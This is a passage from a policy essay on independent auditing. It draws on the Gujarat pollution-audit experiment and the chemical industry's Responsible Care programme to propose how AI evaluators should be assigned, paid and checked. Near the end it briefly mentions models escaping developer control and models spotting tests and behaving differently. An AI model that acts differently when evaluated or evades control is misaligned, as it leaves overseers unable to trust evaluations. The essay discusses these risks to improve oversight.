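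The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no backchecks could keep the extra money without doing a better audit. With backchecks alone, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, which is some evidence of the bonuses' effect, although that comparison was not randomised.

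Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and the researchers used it to combine pollutants measured in different units. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this figure. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

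The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. This fits how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of its responses, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports made the dirtiest factories much more likely to face a serious penalty, but made little difference to those slightly over the limit.

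The reform didn't lead more factories to submit reports. About 30% submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules covered them. As in New York, some of those with the most to hide may have avoided reporting.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the engineers doing the backchecks might start colluding with the auditors.

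### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. All members of the main trade association had to join. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much a company had to reduce its pollution. Each company set its own targets and sent the association an annual assessment of its own progress, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

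King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which facilities must report their emissions of hazardous chemicals. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same part of the industry.

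Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The industry cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully point to great progress. But non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2.

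King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But none of the results showed that the programme helped.

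One possible reason is that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Without the programme, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Once all the companies had adopted the same codes, outsiders could not easily tell the careless ones from the careful ones.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted for the fact that companies choose whether to join a self-regulation program. They used outside influences that made a company more likely to join but should not otherwise have affected its plants' pollution. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members.

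The results for accidents were more favourable. The same two researchers studied them in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), Li, Khanna and Vidovic count that paper among the studies that found that members' performance improved. A plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company may therefore follow voluntary advice on accidents for its own sake.

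### Certification did not clearly help

The trade association told its critics that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to get independent certification.

Two later studies compared members' plants with non-members' before and after the change to test whether it worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

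Certification may still have had some effect despite these results, because serious accidents are rare and even a large sample could miss a modest improvement. But the programme's critics had expected more. King and Lenox had hoped that third-party verification would help outsiders tell clean companies from dirty ones and let the association punish members that fell short.

The design of the certification may explain the disappointing results. A certifier of a management system checks whether a company has procedures and follows them, and a company can do both without cutting its emissions. Members also presumably hired their own certifiers, as audited companies did in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of.

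### Choosing and paying AI auditors

In Gujarat, the same auditors reported differently when someone other than the audited plant chose and paid them. Of the findings there, this one applies most directly to AI, and it shows why relying only on an evaluator's good character is a mistake. METR has published serious objections to Anthropic's evidence, but a system is fragile if it depends on every evaluator being as willing to displease the company it evaluates. Accenture has more to lose from a bad report than the Gujarati auditors had, because it has a joint business with Anthropic.

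Duflo and colleagues say recent American history suggests that reputation isn't enough without a regulator's oversight, though they accept that it may work better in markets with a few large auditors. A big firm could argue that its reputation is worth more than any one client.

When its audits begin, Illinois could avoid the ordinary Gujarati system, in which companies choose and pay their own auditors. A state office could collect fees from developers, assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Each assignment would probably have to last several years, because an evaluator needs months to understand a company's models and records. Duflo and colleagues recommend considering longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

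Random assignment would be harder, because it needs a large pool of qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked on the experiment's factories in the first year, and more auditors wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Only a few organisations can test an advanced model for abilities such as deceiving its developers. If three are qualified, but one already works for the developer and another has no free staff, the state can only assign the third. It could still set the fee and prevent the developer from dismissing the auditor, which would remove much of the conflict of interest.

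### Checking the auditor's work

Backchecks would work for some AI tests. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards failed in 3% of 2,000 attempts. A second team could run the same attempts on the same saved version of the model. If it found failures in 12%, the regulator would have good reason to question the first team. The developer would have to preserve the exact version and settings, which costs little compared with training a model.

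But in Gujarat everyone agreed on what to measure. The legal limit for suspended particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. No comparable unit exists for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. METR and Anthropic agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, but disagreed about whether Anthropic's evidence showed this. Another evaluator could disagree with both without showing that either was wrong.

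Paying evaluators for accuracy is dangerous on the hardest questions, where nobody can measure the truth. If a regulator paid evaluators according to how closely they agreed with a second team, they would learn to predict that team's answers. An evaluator with a new and worrying argument would lose money by making it, at least until the danger became obvious. A flat fee is safer for these questions.

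A factory manager who knows when the auditor is coming can run the pollution controls just for that day, which is why the backchecks in Gujarat were unannounced. An unannounced visit to an AI developer wouldn't help in the same way, because a model may detect a test from its content and behave differently. Evaluators would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, and they aren't yet sure how to build them.

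### Records and penalties

New York's experience suggests that an agreed measure may not solve the problem. Its auditors had a one-line formula, but most employers posted no result, because they had no audit or had decided they didn't need one. The EU's exception for similarly safe models gives AI developers a comparable choice, as does OpenAI's promise to arrange outside tests if it deems them warranted. A simple remedy is to make companies publish their reasons whenever they decide that a requirement doesn't apply. California's SB 53 already does better than Local Law 144 in this respect, because it requires large developers to disclose when they used no outside evaluators.

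The studies of Responsible Care were possible only because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. Without those figures, outsiders would have had only the industry's account of its own progress, which was accurate but incomplete. King and Lenox noted that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is one of them. Developers' incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and each company chooses most of the tests it publishes. Researchers currently cannot find out whether companies that admit outside assessors have fewer serious incidents. Regulators could make such a study possible by requiring every large developer to report incidents in the same format and releasing the counts after a delay.

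Good information is useful only if a regulator is willing to act on it. Gujarat's dirtiest factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity and often did. Audits of AI developers will also need to be backed by penalties.
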